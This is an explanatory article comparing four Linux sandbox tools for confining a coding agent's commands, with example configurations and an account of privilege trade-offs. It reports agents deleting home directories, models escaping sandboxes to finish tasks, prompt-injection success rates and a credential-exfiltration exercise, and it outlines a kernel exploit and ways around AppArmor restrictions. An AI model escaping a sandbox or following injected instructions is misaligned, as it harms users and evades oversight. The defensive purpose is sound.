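# Bubblewrap, Firejail, nsjail and minijail compared as Linux sandboxes for coding agents

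## What do these four tools do, and what does a coding agent need from them?

Bubblewrap, Firejail, nsjail and minijail are Linux command-line programs that run another program in a sandbox, where it has access to only part of the machine's files, processes, network and privileges. They were written to contain desktop applications, network servers and system services. They can also confine the shell commands of a coding agent, a program in which a language model reads a codebase, edits it and runs commands to check its work.

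Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug, and the agent runs the project's tests with `npm test`. Linux gives that command all the rights of the developer who started the agent. The tests can read the private keys in `~/.ssh`, which give access to the developer's servers and code repositories. They can also delete the home directory or send whatever they find to any address on the internet. A test suite needs almost none of this access. A sandbox backend is the program or kernel feature that an agent calls to confine each command. With one, the agent can run the same tests with access to the project directory, the language runtime, some system libraries and little else.

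### Who might be behind a harmful command

Sometimes the model makes a mistake. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) recorded a case in which Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, wiped most of a user's Mac by running `rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/`, where `~/` is the whole home directory. In July 2026 Willison (2026) quoted Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of similar reports about GPT-5.6. The model had tried to point the `HOME` variable at a temporary directory and deleted the real home directory instead, most commonly when Codex, OpenAI's agent, ran with full access and no sandbox. Even a crude sandbox prevents this kind of accident if the home directory is absent or read-only. A more capable model can also bypass restrictions deliberately. *How we contain Claude across products* reports that Anthropic has seen its models "helpfully" escape a sandbox to finish a task.

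A model can also follow instructions that an attacker has planted in text the agent reads, such as an issue report, a web page or a source file. This is called prompt injection. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested a case very close to the one above, in which the user asked the agent to run the tests and a test file contained the attack. With a plain request, the attack success rate was 51.3% against Codex with GPT-5.4 and 12.5% against Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6. It was 11.8% against OpenCode, another agent, with the same GPT-5.4, so the program around the model evidently matters a great deal.

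Attacks collected from real repositories succeed less often. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) replayed 43 such attacks from GitHub against five then-current models, using mock tools. Four models never followed the injected instructions, while gpt-5.6-luna, the smallest and fastest, followed them in 8 cases. Each model faced each attack only once, so the four clean records are encouraging but don't prove immunity. The gpt-5.6-luna result matters because small, fast models are a natural choice for agents that run on every new issue.

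Finally, the model can start hostile code without making a mistake, because installing a package can run that package's own scripts. In August 2026, a worm called ChainDrop spread through npm, the main registry of JavaScript packages. Unit 42 (2026), the security research group of Palo Alto Networks, counted over 400 infected packages. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) reported more than 1,300 infected package versions, with 2 billion combined monthly downloads. According to Unit 42, one added `preinstall` line starts the worm in the background, and the installation finishes without an error or a warning. The worm then collects SSH keys, npm and GitHub tokens, and cloud credentials, and uses stolen publishing tokens to infect more packages.

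Asking the developer to approve every command is a poor alternative to a sandbox. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approved roughly 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as they saw more of them. After the company added an operating-system sandbox, where commands run largely without interruption, prompts fell by 84%.

### The kernel features that the tools share

The four tools mostly prepare restrictions that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, enforces. Niemi's *Survey of Real-World Process Sandboxing* calls this arrangement process-wrapping, in which a manager program sets up the restrictions and starts the confined program, which inherits them.

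Most of the preparation involves namespaces. A namespace gives a process its own view of one kind of resource, and the process can use only what is in that view. Seven kinds of namespace matter here.

| Namespace | What a process gets from a new one |
|---|---|
| Mount | Its own file tree |
| PID | Its own process list, without the processes outside |
| Network | Its own network interfaces, at first only a loopback device that leads nowhere |
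| User | Its own numbering of users and groups |
| IPC | Its own shared memory, semaphores and message queues |
| UTS | Its own hostname |
| Cgroup | Its own view of the resource-control groups described below |

A new mount namespace becomes useful through bind mounts. A bind mount makes an existing file or directory appear at another place in the file tree, optionally read-only. A tool can start from an empty tree and bind in only what the command needs. With bubblewrap, whose command is `bwrap`, a simplified sandbox for the test suite looks like this:

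```
bwrap --ro-bind /usr /usr --symlink usr/bin /bin \
      --symlink usr/lib /lib --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
      --proc /proc --dev /dev --tmpfs /tmp \
      --bind /home/ana/shop /home/ana/shop \
      --chdir /home/ana/shop \
      --unshare-all --new-session \
      npm test
```

In the new tree, the system's programs are read-only and the project is writable. `--unshare-all` adds the other namespaces, including an empty network namespace. The command doesn't need to block `/home/ana/.ssh` because that directory does not exist in the new tree.

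Creating most namespaces requires privilege. Linux divides the power of root, the administrator account, into more than 30 capabilities. CAP_SYS_BOOT permits a reboot, for example, while CAP_SYS_ADMIN covers mounting and so much else that Niemi calls its range unfortunate. Ordinary users have none of these capabilities, but a sandbox tool can get around this in two ways. An administrator can mark the tool setuid root, a file setting that makes it run with root's privileges whoever starts it. Or the tool can create an unprivileged user namespace, in which an ordinary user has root-like powers over only that namespace's own resources. In an example from the nsjail documentation, the shell runs as user 0 (root) inside the namespace and as user 69664 outside it. The choice between these methods greatly affects a tool's security, as the next section explains.

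Setuid programs are also a risk inside a sandbox, because a confined command could run one and gain root's powers. A process can prevent this by setting the no_new_privs flag, after which setuid programs grant no extra privilege to it or its children. Bubblewrap's README describes setuid programs as the traditional way out of older confinement methods such as chroot, which only changes the directory a process treats as the top of the file tree.

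A process without capabilities can still call on most of the kernel's code, and any of that code may contain a bug. A seccomp filter reduces how much of that code the process can reach. It is a small program in the kernel that allows a system call (a request from a program to the kernel), refuses it or kills the caller. *Minijail* (Edge, 2016) reports a talk in which Jorge Lucangeli Obes of Google said that the `cat` program needs nine of about 350 system calls. The filter can check only a call's number and raw arguments, and a file name reaches it as a memory address. It can therefore forbid opening files altogether, but it cannot allow access to the project while forbidding access to `~/.ssh`. That distinction has to come from the mount namespace or from a check deeper in the kernel.

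Landlock is such a check. It lets an unprivileged process restrict its own access to files and some network operations, and its children inherit the restriction. Landlock doesn't change the file tree, so a confined program may find that `~/.ssh` exists but be unable to open it.

None of this stops a program from using up the machine's memory or processor time. Linux can limit the resources of each process, such as its address space, but a test suite that starts 20 workers with a 4 GB limit each may still use 80 GB. Control groups, or cgroups, cap the total memory, processor time and process count of a group of processes.

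A sandbox tool has to apply these features in a workable order. It creates the namespaces and mounts the files while it still has the capabilities to do so, then drops the capabilities and sets no_new_privs. It installs the seccomp filter near the end, since the filter might block system calls that the setup requires, and then starts the command.

### Where the tools come from

Bubblewrap grew out of Flatpak, a system for distributing Linux desktop applications, and inherits code from a helper program in xdg-app, Flatpak's earlier name. According to its listing in a public index of open-source projects, the repository dates from February 2016 and the code is in C. Other programs typically run bubblewrap, and the current manual page, *BWRAP(1)*, says users are unlikely to type the command themselves. The README says that bubblewrap is "not a complete, ready-made sandbox with a specific security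 policy", so the strength of the sandbox depends on the arguments the calling program supplies. *Release 0.12.0* removed the option to install bubblewrap setuid root, so anything written about the tool before August 2026 needs checking against that release.

Firejail is for desktop users. When someone runs `firejail firefox`, it applies a ready-made profile for that browser. Its manual page lists profiles for Firefox, Chromium, the VLC media player and the Transmission file-sharing client, among others, and a restrictive default for programs without their own. Firejail is written in C and hosted under the GitHub account netblue30. It runs setuid root, so a bug in it could give an attacker root, according to the manual page.

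Nsjail is written in C++. Its repository has been under Google's GitHub account since May 2015, although it is "NOT an official Google product", according to its README. The README lists three uses: isolating network services, hosting capture-the-flag (CTF) hacking contests, and containing fuzzers, which feed random input to software to make it fail. For a CTF contest, nsjail can listen on a network port and give each person who connects a jailed shell. It also includes time and memory limits and Kafel, a small language for writing seccomp filters.

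Minijail confines system services on ChromeOS and Android. Google built it so that the developers of those services would not each have to become experts in Linux security. Lucangeli's example was the Bluetooth service, which ran as root on his own laptop while listening for wireless signals, although it needed only to manage network interfaces and open sockets. The current version, a C rewrite of an earlier program, consists of a library that a service can use to confine itself and a launcher named `minijail0`. According to Google's *Minijail*, the project's official README, the tool is meant for known programs that might contain bugs, not malicious ones.

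### What an agent's backend has to do

A coding agent starts many short commands on a developer's own machine, in a directory full of important work, and none of the four tools was originally built for quite that job.

- The backend must start quickly, because the agent calls it for every command, down to a one-line `ls`.
- It must work without root. Developers run agents from ordinary accounts, and an agent with administrator rights would be a bigger danger than most of the commands it runs. Minijail met this demand only after its makers added user namespaces; before that, `minijail0` had to run as root.
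- It must hide secrets. In an internal exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into pasting a prompt that told Claude to send off the contents of `~/.aws/credentials`. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs, and since the request came from the user, nothing looked amiss to the model's own defenses. A suitable backend setting is not always the default one. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code says that sandboxed commands can read credential files unless the user lists them as protected. Secrets in environment variables need separate treatment, as hiding files does nothing for them.
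- The project must stay writable, though not all of it. ChainDrop left behind a `.vscode/tasks.json` file, which ran the worm again when a developer opened the project in the VS Code editor. It also wrote a `.claude/settings.json` file meant to do the same whenever Claude Code started a session, though in the build that Unit 42 analyzed this second route never reached the worm's main code. A command could write such files from inside a sandbox and have them run outside it later. Claude Code's sandbox therefore denies writes to these files and to Git's hooks, even within the project.
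- It must control the network more finely than on or off. Tests and builds download packages, so many agents cannot work with no network at all. Claude Code on Linux puts the command in an empty network namespace and leaves one exit, a proxy outside the sandbox that checks each hostname against a list. Even this can leak. In a case that an outside researcher disclosed to Anthropic, a malicious file got Claude Cowork, the company's agent for general office work, to upload a user's files to an attacker's account at Anthropic itself, an address that the list had to allow.
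- It must limit runaway processes. A model that writes an endless loop or a test that keeps spawning copies of itself can freeze the developer's machine without any malice.
- It must fail visibly. When a required package such as bubblewrap is missing, Claude Code by default runs commands with no sandbox at all, and a user who wants it to stop instead has to set `failIfUnavailable`. The agent also has to tell a broken sandbox from a failing test. Bubblewrap returns the exit status of the command it ran, and on request it writes separate status messages once the command has started and again when it ends, so a caller can notice that the command never ran.

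### One kernel for everything

With all four tools, whatever the options, the confined command runs on the same kernel as the rest of the machine, and that kernel enforces every restriction described above. A kernel flaw can therefore let a command bypass the namespaces, the filter and the file rules together. User namespaces add to this risk because they let ordinary users reach kernel code that only root could reach before. Bubblewrap's README cites CVE-2016-3135, a 2016 case in which user namespaces allowed a local privilege escalation, meaning that someone with an ordinary account could gain root. A good seccomp filter lowers the risk by blocking parts of the kernel that the command doesn't need, but it can block less for a test suite, which needs many more system calls than `cat` does.

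This matters more for a malicious package, which can include code that exploits a kernel bug, than for a mistyped `rm`. The usual defense against such an attack is a virtual machine, which has its own kernel, so a flaw in the guest's kernel does not by itself give access to the host. A virtual machine also takes longer to start because it has to boot. Anthropic accepts that delay for Cowork, whose users it does not expect to judge shell commands, while Claude Code on Linux uses bubblewrap.

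## Where does each tool get the privilege to build a sandbox?

A sandbox tool needs CAP_SYS_ADMIN to mount files and to create any namespace other than a user namespace, but the developer's shell that starts the agent lacks it. The tool can get the capability from real root or from a new user namespace.

A user namespace provides a weaker form of root privilege. For example, a process there can create a mount namespace and arrange its file tree, but it can't load a kernel module or mount the machine's hard disk. Ubuntu's *Understanding AppArmor User Namespace Restriction* explains that when the process opens a file, the kernel still applies the permissions of the real user outside the namespace.

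*ExploitGym* (2026), a benchmark of whether AI agents can turn known vulnerabilities into working attacks, relies on this difference in its kernel tasks. The agent runs under nsjail in a virtual machine and has to read a secret from a raw disk device. A process that is root only inside a user namespace can't open the device, so the agent must become root on the virtual machine itself.

### How each tool starts a command

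Bubblewrap starts with only the developer's own privileges. It creates a user namespace, a mount namespace and any others the caller requested, which gives its process CAP_SYS_ADMIN inside them. It then mounts an empty in-memory file system, adds the bind mounts in the order of the arguments, and makes the result the root of the file tree. By default, it drops all its capabilities before running the command.

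But unless something prevents it, the command can create a user namespace of its own, where it has capabilities again and can reach more of the kernel. Bubblewrap's `--disable-userns` option prevents this. According to the bubblewrap manual, the tool sets the limit on user namespaces to one and then moves the command into a nested namespace, where it cannot raise the limit. The option requires `--unshare-user`, so the example sandbox for `npm test`, which has only `--unshare-all`, would need both options. A test suite that launches Chrome may then fail, because Chrome uses user namespaces for its own sandbox.

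Firejail is setuid, so it starts with the powers of real root. It reads its options and looks for a profile, first in `~/.config/firejail/` and then in `/etc/firejail/`. The user owns the first directory, so a program with access to root's powers is processing text that any code in the user's account can write. Firejail then creates mount, PID and UTS namespaces without a user namespace. Firejail's usage guide describes the sequence as "we build the sandbox as root, drop privileges", after which the browser or other program starts as a regular user.

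Firejail's developers added macros that drop root privileges, temporarily or permanently, in the parts of that setup that don't need them. Carpenter (2017), in *Firejail local root exploit*, found that some of the code still lacked this protection. He had tested the program a couple of times over the previous year and thought that plenty of easily exploitable bugs remained. Firejail has changed since then, but it still has the design he criticized.

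Like bubblewrap, nsjail normally starts by creating a user namespace. The example logs in Google's README contain `clone_newuser:true` even when the user set no user namespace option. By default, nsjail also drops all capabilities and sets no_new_privs, and its help text marks the option to disable no_new_privs as dangerous. An ordinary user can map only their own user ID into the namespace. If a jail needs another ID, an administrator can assign one in `/etc/subuid`, and nsjail then calls a small privileged helper to set up the mapping.

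Some jobs still require real root. Nsjail can give a jail its own address on the local network by cloning the machine's Ethernet interface, and the README's example of this uses `sudo`. Nsjail can also run without a user namespace, using `--disable_clone_newuser`, but then it has to start as root. A coding agent would rarely need either, since a proxy can provide network access without a cloned interface.

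Minijail usually starts as root. On ChromeOS, the init system, which runs as root, starts a service by calling `minijail0` from the service's start-up script. In an example from Chromium's *Sandboxing ChromeOS system services*, the script starts `permission_broker` as the user `devbroker`, with two capabilities that let it change the ownership and attributes of files. Minijail creates the namespaces and mounts while it is still root, then switches to the service's user and drops every capability the script hasn't listed. Chromium's sample configuration creates network, IPC, cgroup, PID, UTS and mount namespaces but no user namespace, because root doesn't need one to create the others.

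The order of the last steps depends on the `-n` option, which sets no_new_privs. The kernel accepts a seccomp filter only from a process that has CAP_SYS_ADMIN or has set this flag. Without `-n`, minijail must therefore install the filter before it drops its privileges, so the filter has to allow the system calls that change the user and drop capabilities. The confined service can still make those calls afterward. With `-n`, minijail can drop its privileges first and then install a stricter filter.

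A developer can also run `minijail0` without root by adding `-U`, which creates a user namespace. A coding agent on a laptop would need this mode. The ChromeOS arrangement would suit a server where the init system starts the agent's commands, but the administrator has to trust whatever passes those commands to a root process.

### Why bubblewrap dropped setuid mode

Until 2026, bubblewrap could also run setuid root. Distributions used this mode where the kernel didn't let ordinary users create user namespaces, according to *bubblewrap CVE-2026-41163*, which McVittie (2026) wrote on behalf of the maintainers. These were mainly Debian up to version 10 and Red Hat Enterprise Linux up to version 7, and both switched to a non-setuid installation in their next major versions. Arch Linux still had an optional `bubblewrap-suid` package for its hardened kernel, and Gentoo users could choose setuid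 mode at build time.

Setuid bubblewrap had a narrower aim than Firejail. Its earlier security policy was that it should give a malicious user nothing they couldn't already get on a kernel that allows unprivileged user namespaces. It therefore had to refuse some requests, such as overlay mounts, which merge several directories into one. In April 2026 the maintainers disclosed CVE-2026-41163, a flaw that let a local user bypass such a refusal.

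Bubblewrap's *Release 0.11.2*, published on 23 April, fixed the problem and made setuid support a build option that is off by default. If bubblewrap is built without the option, it refuses to run when its binary is setuid. The maintainers recommended leaving the option off so that distributions could safely ignore any flaw that affects only setuid mode.

Version 0.12.0 removed the option in August. The maintainers explain in the bubblewrap release notes that other changes in that version had made setuid mode difficult to support, and that "basically all modern linux distributions" now allow unprivileged user namespaces "to some extent". The qualification "to some extent" matters on Ubuntu, as the end of this section explains. An administrator who makes a current version setuid by hand gets the message `bwrap: setuid use of bubblewrap is not supported`, according to Debian's *bubblewrap kernel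 requirements*.

The removal limits the damage that a bug in bubblewrap can do. When an ordinary user starts bubblewrap, it has no privilege that the user lacks, so a malicious user could do anything it does by writing a similar tool, as its security policy points out. A bug may still let a confined command escape into the developer's account and reach the SSH keys and cloud credentials there, but the bug alone does not give the command root. This limit does not apply when root starts bubblewrap, for instance when an agent runs as root on a build server.

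### The case against setuid

Any program running under the developer's account can try to become root by exploiting a bug in a setuid tool, even if the tool isn't sandboxing that program. For example, if Firejail is installed and the developer runs `npm install` outside the agent and without a sandbox, a malicious package script can call `firejail` with whatever options and profiles the script's author chose and try to exploit it.

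In *community/firejail*, an Alpine Linux developer proposed leaving Firejail out of the distribution's 3.14 release. The developer argued that because Firejail is setuid and runs arbitrary programs, any violation of the sandbox could lead directly to root. The developer also cited broken profiles and numerous earlier vulnerabilities, but was willing to keep the package if someone had a plan to reduce the risk and repair the profiles.

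Firejail's developers acknowledge the danger and advise against installing Firejail on a server where many people log in. They describe the project as a volunteer effort for home users and offer several ways to reduce the risk on other machines.

An administrator can list Firejail's permitted users in `/etc/firejail/firejail.users`. If a user who isn't on the list runs Firejail, it tries to start the requested command with no sandbox, according to the manual page for that file. An agent under a newly created account could therefore run every command unconfined. Alternatively, the administrator can create a `firejail` group and let only its members run the Firejail executable. Other users then get "Permission denied", which an agent can detect.

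Both methods protect the machine from its other users. They offer much less protection on a laptop with one developer, because the agent and every package script run under the account that is allowed to use Firejail.

A third setting, `force-nonewprivs`, applies no_new_privs to every sandbox, whatever its profile contains. Without this flag, a user might arrange the files inside a Firejail sandbox to mislead a setuid program such as `su`. Firejail's developers believe that the flag deals with most of the setuid problems that people will blame on Firejail. It takes effect only after the sandbox has started, so it can't stop an attack on the setup that Firejail performs as root. It can also break Chromium-based browsers, which need a setuid helper where ordinary users can't create user namespaces, and one reader of the guide reported that VirtualBox stopped working.

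### The case against unprivileged user namespaces

User namespaces let bubblewrap run without setuid, but the kernel makes them available to every program in the account, including a malicious script. Ubuntu argues that this is a risk even if the namespace code has no bugs, because the script can exploit a bug in any of the kernel code that user namespaces expose.

The networking code has been a frequent target. *Update unprivileged_userns_restriction* (Johansen, 2023) gives two examples. To exploit CVE-2022-25636, an attacker must add firewall rules, which requires CAP_NET_ADMIN, and to exploit CVE-2020-14386, open a kind of socket that requires CAP_NET_RAW. An ordinary user has neither capability but can obtain both in new user and network namespaces. *linux* (2022) asks Debian to disable unprivileged user namespaces by default and lists six flaws from 2019 to 2022 that this would have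 blocked.

A flaw called OVSwrap showed that the problem still existed in July 2026. In *OVSwrap (CVE-2026-64531)*, manizada (2026) reports finding it in Open vSwitch, a virtual network switch in the kernel. The attacker gets CAP_NET_ADMIN by creating a user namespace and a network namespace, then sends the switch a list of packet-handling instructions. The kernel expands the list to more than 65,535 bytes but stores its length in a 16-bit field, so the stored length wraps around to a small value. When the kernel reads the list back, it resumes in the wrong place and treats data planted by the attacker as instructions. The published exploit uses this to alter a process's credentials, then writes a rule that gives the attacker root.

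The exploit worked on the default configurations of Debian 12 and 13, Fedora 42 to 44, Arch Linux and many others. Kernel versions 6.12.97, 6.18.40 and 7.1.5, among others, include fixes. A command in a bubblewrap sandbox without `--disable-userns` may be able to reach the same code by creating its own namespaces, but manizada did not test whether the exploit works from inside a container.

Ubuntu cites a Google report as saying that 44% of the exploits Google saw needed unprivileged user namespaces. Johansen gives the same number and links to a post by Google (2023) about 42 kernel exploits submitted to its reward program. The figure isn't in the text of that post, which refers readers to a spreadsheet for the details of each vulnerability. The post reports that 60% of the past year's submissions exploited io_uring, a newer interface for fast input and output, which an ordinary process can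 use without a user namespace.

These percentages cover exploits that researchers submitted for money, so they are a poor guide to what malware authors do. The 44% also means that more than half of the exploits would have worked with user namespaces turned off. Google has still treated the feature as a significant shortcut. An earlier version of its reward rules offered $21,000 for an exploit against one type of system, but half that if the exploit used user namespaces or io_uring.

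iximiuz Labs' *Are user namespaces good for your health?*, a commentary from August 2026, repeats an estimate that user namespaces increase the part of the kernel exposed to a container by over 200%. That estimate deserves less weight because it comes from Edera, a company that sells virtual-machine isolation as the alternative. The commentary's more useful point is that a capable agent might chain several kernel flaws together by itself.

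### Which risk is smaller?

Before bubblewrap dropped setuid mode, some users preferred it because it exposed less of the kernel. kfm (2018) objected that Gentoo built bubblewrap without setuid support, so people had to open user namespaces to everybody when a single program designed for setuid use would have been enough. The argument is reasonable on a machine where user namespaces are otherwise off, because one small program is much easier to review than all the kernel code that the namespaces expose.

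A setuid sandbox adds its own risk and leaves the kernel just as exposed if user namespaces are already on, as they are by default on most current distributions. A developer on standard Debian or Fedora therefore doesn't reduce the kernel's exposure by choosing Firejail over bubblewrap.

Turning off user namespaces also disables the sandboxes that depend on them. In *Recent Glycin sandboxing vs. unprivileged user namespaces*, an Arch Linux user who had turned them off noticed the repeated warning "Glycin running without sandbox." Glycin is a library that opens images, and it uses bubblewrap so that a malicious picture can't attack the rest of the system. The user had made the kernel harder to attack but had unintentionally removed the protection around the image decoders. *User Namespace*, from the security-focused Linux distribution Kicksecure, quotes Flatpak's documentation on the same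 trade-off. Kicksecure decided against setuid bubblewrap too.

A sensible compromise for a coding agent is for the administrator to leave user namespaces on and let bubblewrap use one to build the sandbox, with `--disable-userns` set so that the confined command can't create another. This prevents the agent's commands from attacking the kernel through a new user namespace, but programs that the developer runs outside the sandbox still can, so the machine still needs prompt kernel updates.

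### When the distribution restricts user namespaces

On Debian, setting `kernel.unprivileged_userns_clone` to 0 stops ordinary users from creating user namespaces, and setting `user.max_user_namespaces` to 0 stops everyone from creating them. Debian recommends the second to administrators who need this hardening, but bubblewrap fails with either. Administrators can also forbid only new network namespaces. This would have blocked OVSwrap, but agents would lose the empty network namespace that Claude Code, for example, uses to force all traffic through its proxy.

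Since version 24.04, Ubuntu has used AppArmor to restrict user namespaces by default. AppArmor is a part of the kernel that applies a separate set of rules, called a profile, to each program. A process may create and use a user namespace if its profile contains a `userns` rule or if it already has CAP_SYS_ADMIN. Chrome's profile contains this rule. In *Enable unprivileged user namespace restrictions by default*, the proposal for 24.04, Ubuntu's developers planned no such profile for `bwrap`. Bubblewrap can start any program in a new user namespace, so malware could have used an exempt `bwrap` to avoid the restriction.

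| Tool | From a developer's account, with user namespaces blocked | Started as root |
|---|---|---|
| Bubblewrap | Fails | Works without a user namespace |
| Firejail | Works, because it is setuid root | Works |
| nsjail | Fails with its normal settings | Works, if necessary with `--disable_clone_newuser` |
| minijail | Can install a seccomp filter with `-n` but can't create namespaces | Works, as on ChromeOS |

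Firejail is thus the only one of the four that can build its full sandbox from an ordinary account on such a machine, because it kept the design that bubblewrap's maintainers abandoned. Giving the agent root so that one of the other tools will start would be unwise, because any mistake made before the sandbox is in place would happen with root privileges.

Ubuntu offers a better solution for bubblewrap, a profile written for `bwrap` that an administrator can install. The profile lets bubblewrap create the namespace and use capabilities during setup, but denies capabilities to the programs it starts. It applies to a particular file path, so it may not cover a copy of bubblewrap bundled with an agent. The administrator can instead set `kernel.apparmor_restrict_unprivileged_userns` to 0, which lifts the restriction for every program on the machine.

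The security company Qualys found three ways around the restriction, including switching to a more permissive profile with the command `aa-exec`. The OVSwrap exploit worked this way on Ubuntu 24.04, although the restriction blocked the direct route. Ubuntu 26.04's default policy stopped the exploit. For older versions, Ubuntu advises administrators to set `kernel.apparmor_restrict_unprivileged_unconfined` to 1, which prevents the switch.

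When an agent's sandbox fails on Ubuntu, the kernel log can help identify the cause. In *Need assistance with DENIED userns_create for non-root podman inside an Incus container*, a mailing-list exchange from January 2026, the log entry that identified the cause contained `apparmor="DENIED"` and `operation="userns_create"`. If a similar entry names `bwrap`, the agent's command never ran, so the model should not look for a bug in the tests.

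## What files, processes, network and memory can a confined command reach?

Ada's coding agent needs to run `pytest`, a program that runs Python tests, in `/home/ada/project`. The tests should have read-only access to the system directories and write access to the project. They should not see anything else in Ada's home directory or have a network connection. They may run at most 200 processes, which together may use at most 2 GB of memory. Python and pytest came with the distribution, so both are in `/usr`. If Ada had installed Python under her home directory, each configuration below would need one more read-only directory.

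All four tools can meet the requirements for files and the network. Only nsjail can also cap the memory and process count of a whole sandbox, so the other three need a cgroup created separately. On most distributions, the easiest way to create one is with systemd's `systemd-run` command, which can start a program in a scope, a new cgroup with its own limits.

### Bubblewrap starts with an empty tree

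```
systemd-run --user --scope --quiet \
    -p MemoryMax=2G -p MemorySwapMax=0 -p TasksMax=200 \
  bwrap \
    --ro-bind /usr /usr --ro-bind /etc /etc \
    --symlink usr/bin /bin --symlink usr/lib /lib \
    --symlink usr/lib64 /lib64 \
    --proc /proc --dev /dev --tmpfs /tmp \
    --bind /home/ada/project /home/ada/project \
    --unshare-all --unshare-user --disable-userns \
    --new-session --die-with-parent \
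    --clearenv --setenv PATH /usr/bin --setenv HOME /tmp \
    --chdir /home/ada/project \
    /usr/bin/pytest
```

The first two lines create the scope because the current manual page, Arch Linux's *bwrap*, lists no option for limiting memory or the number of processes. `MemoryMax` also covers files in the sandbox's in-memory `/tmp`, and `MemorySwapMax=0` stops the tests from using swap space on top of the 2 GB. `TasksMax` counts threads as well as processes, so a heavily threaded test suite reaches the limit before it has 200 processes. If the tests run out of memory, the kernel kills at least one of them. An exit status of 137 means that signal 9 killed the process, so the agent should suspect the memory limit before it looks for a bug in the tests.

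Pytest can reach only the files that the bubblewrap options add. The two `--ro-bind` options provide the system's programs and settings. Ada's ordinary permissions still apply to them, so the tests can't read the password hashes in `/etc/shadow`. The symlinks make paths such as `/bin/sh` work. To mount the project, bubblewrap creates `/home/ada` in the in-memory tree, which contains only `project`. A test can write a file next to the project, but the file disappears when the sandbox exits. Adding `--remount-ro /` after the mounts would make such a write fail, which is easier to notice than a missing file.

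`--unshare-all` hides Ada's other processes and removes network access. Without it, the tests would share her network connection and could kill her editor or the agent. `--new-session` stops the tests from feeding keystrokes to her terminal, which would run as commands outside the sandbox. `--clearenv` removes environment variables, which often contain API keys, and the two `--setenv` options put back what pytest needs.

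Tests sometimes leave a server running in the background. Bubblewrap returns pytest's exit status as soon as pytest ends, but a helper process keeps the sandbox running until every other process in it has finished. With `--die-with-parent`, the remaining processes die when bubblewrap exits. An agent that starts a development server for use in later commands must omit this option and keep track of the server.

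The order of the mounts matters. Suppose Ada wants to protect the project's Git hooks, scripts that Git would later run outside the sandbox. She can add this line after the project's `--bind`:

```
--ro-bind /home/ada/project/.git/hooks /home/ada/project/.git/hooks
```

If the read-only mount came first, the writable project mount would cover it and remove the protection without an error message. Files that don't exist yet are harder to protect. If the project has no `.vscode` directory, `--ro-bind` on that path fails and the tests don't start. `--ro-bind-try` skips the missing directory, but then a malicious test can create it and add a `tasks.json` file like the one the ChainDrop worm left behind. The caller could mount an empty read-only directory there, but bubblewrap would first have to create the mount point in Ada's real project.

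Bubblewrap can also discard a command's changes to the project. If Ada replaces the project's `--bind` with `--overlay-src /home/ada/project --tmp-overlay /home/ada/project`, the tests read the real files, but their changes are kept in memory. This is useful for trying a package whose installation scripts she doesn't trust, though the scripts can still read the source code.

### Firejail starts with the host's tree

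Firejail takes the opposite approach. According to its manual page, Debian's *Firejail*, a sandbox without any options has the machine's existing file tree, with `/usr`, `/etc`, `/var` and the other main system directories read-only and `/home` and `/tmp` writable. Other users' home directories are hidden, but Ada's own is not. A working configuration therefore has to remove things:

```
systemd-run --user --scope --quiet \
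    -p MemoryMax=2G -p MemorySwapMax=0 -p TasksMax=200 \
  env -i HOME=/home/ada PATH=/usr/bin \
  firejail --quiet --noprofile \
    --whitelist=/home/ada/project \
    --private-cwd=/home/ada/project \
    --private-tmp --private-dev --disable-mnt \
    --blacklist=/run/user/1000 --nogroups \
    --dbus-user=none --dbus-system=none --x11=none \
    --net=none --ipc-namespace \
    --caps.drop=all --noroot --nonewprivs \
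    --seccomp --restrict-namespaces \
    --deterministic-exit-code --deterministic-shutdown \
    /usr/bin/pytest
```

Firejail's `--whitelist` option mounts an empty in-memory directory over Ada's home directory, then mounts the real project inside it. Changes to the project persist, but anything else the tests write in the home directory disappears when the sandbox exits. The option affects only the top directory that contains the named path, so it leaves `/opt` and `/srv` unchanged. `--private-tmp` replaces `/tmp`, `--private-dev` limits the available devices, and `--disable-mnt` blocks external drives under `/mnt` and `/media`.

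The next two lines of options deal with sockets, which programs use to communicate. Desktop programs keep many of them in `/run/user/1000`, where 1000 is Ada's user number. One may belong to an SSH agent that signs with her keys, so the tests could log in to her servers without reading `~/.ssh`. Another belongs to D-Bus, the desktop's message system, and Bubblewrap's README warns that a sandboxed program with access to it can use systemd to run commands outside the sandbox. The connection to the X11 display server would let a test record Ada's keystrokes. If she is a member of the `docker` group, she can also control Docker through a socket in `/run`, which amounts to root access. `--nogroups` runs the tests without that membership.

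None of these sockets exist in the bubblewrap sandbox, because no option mounted `/run`. With Firejail, Ada has to know about each socket, and programs she installs later may add more.

By default, Firejail keeps the sandbox running until its last process ends and returns that process's exit status. If a background server finishes after pytest, the agent could get the server's status and conclude that failing tests had passed. The last options before the command change both defaults. `--deterministic-exit-code` returns pytest's status, and `--deterministic-shutdown` closes the sandbox when pytest ends.

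`env -i` clears the environment, because Firejail can remove single variables by name but has no option to remove them all.

### Ready-made profiles and the objection to path lists

The Firejail command above uses `--noprofile`, but most people use Firejail for its profiles. A profile is a text file with the same kinds of settings as the command line: paths to hide, paths to allow, and rules for the network, devices and capabilities. The Firefox profile, for example, already covers the directories, sound devices and D-Bus services the browser needs. Bubblewrap has no built-in settings for particular applications. Its README gives PulseAudio, a Linux sound server, as an example of something Firejail specifically supports and bubblewrap doesn't.

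Profiles help a coding agent less, because Firejail chooses the profile by the name of the program it starts, and agents usually start a shell with a line such as `pytest && git diff`. One profile then has to suit every command the shell might run. Firejail's default profile also doesn't account for which project the agent is working on. Ada would have to write her own profile, which removes much of Firejail's advantage over bubblewrap.

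Firejail's `--build` option drafts a list of allowed paths by running the program in a very relaxed sandbox. The manual recommends this only for developing and debugging profiles. It would be a poor choice for a package that might be hostile, since the package runs almost unconfined while Firejail builds the list.

Firejail's `--tracelog` option can also write attempts to open hidden files to the system log. An agent could use the log to explain a "Permission denied" error. In a bubblewrap sandbox, the same attempt produces "No such file or directory", and the agent may waste time trying to restore a file that still exists outside the sandbox.

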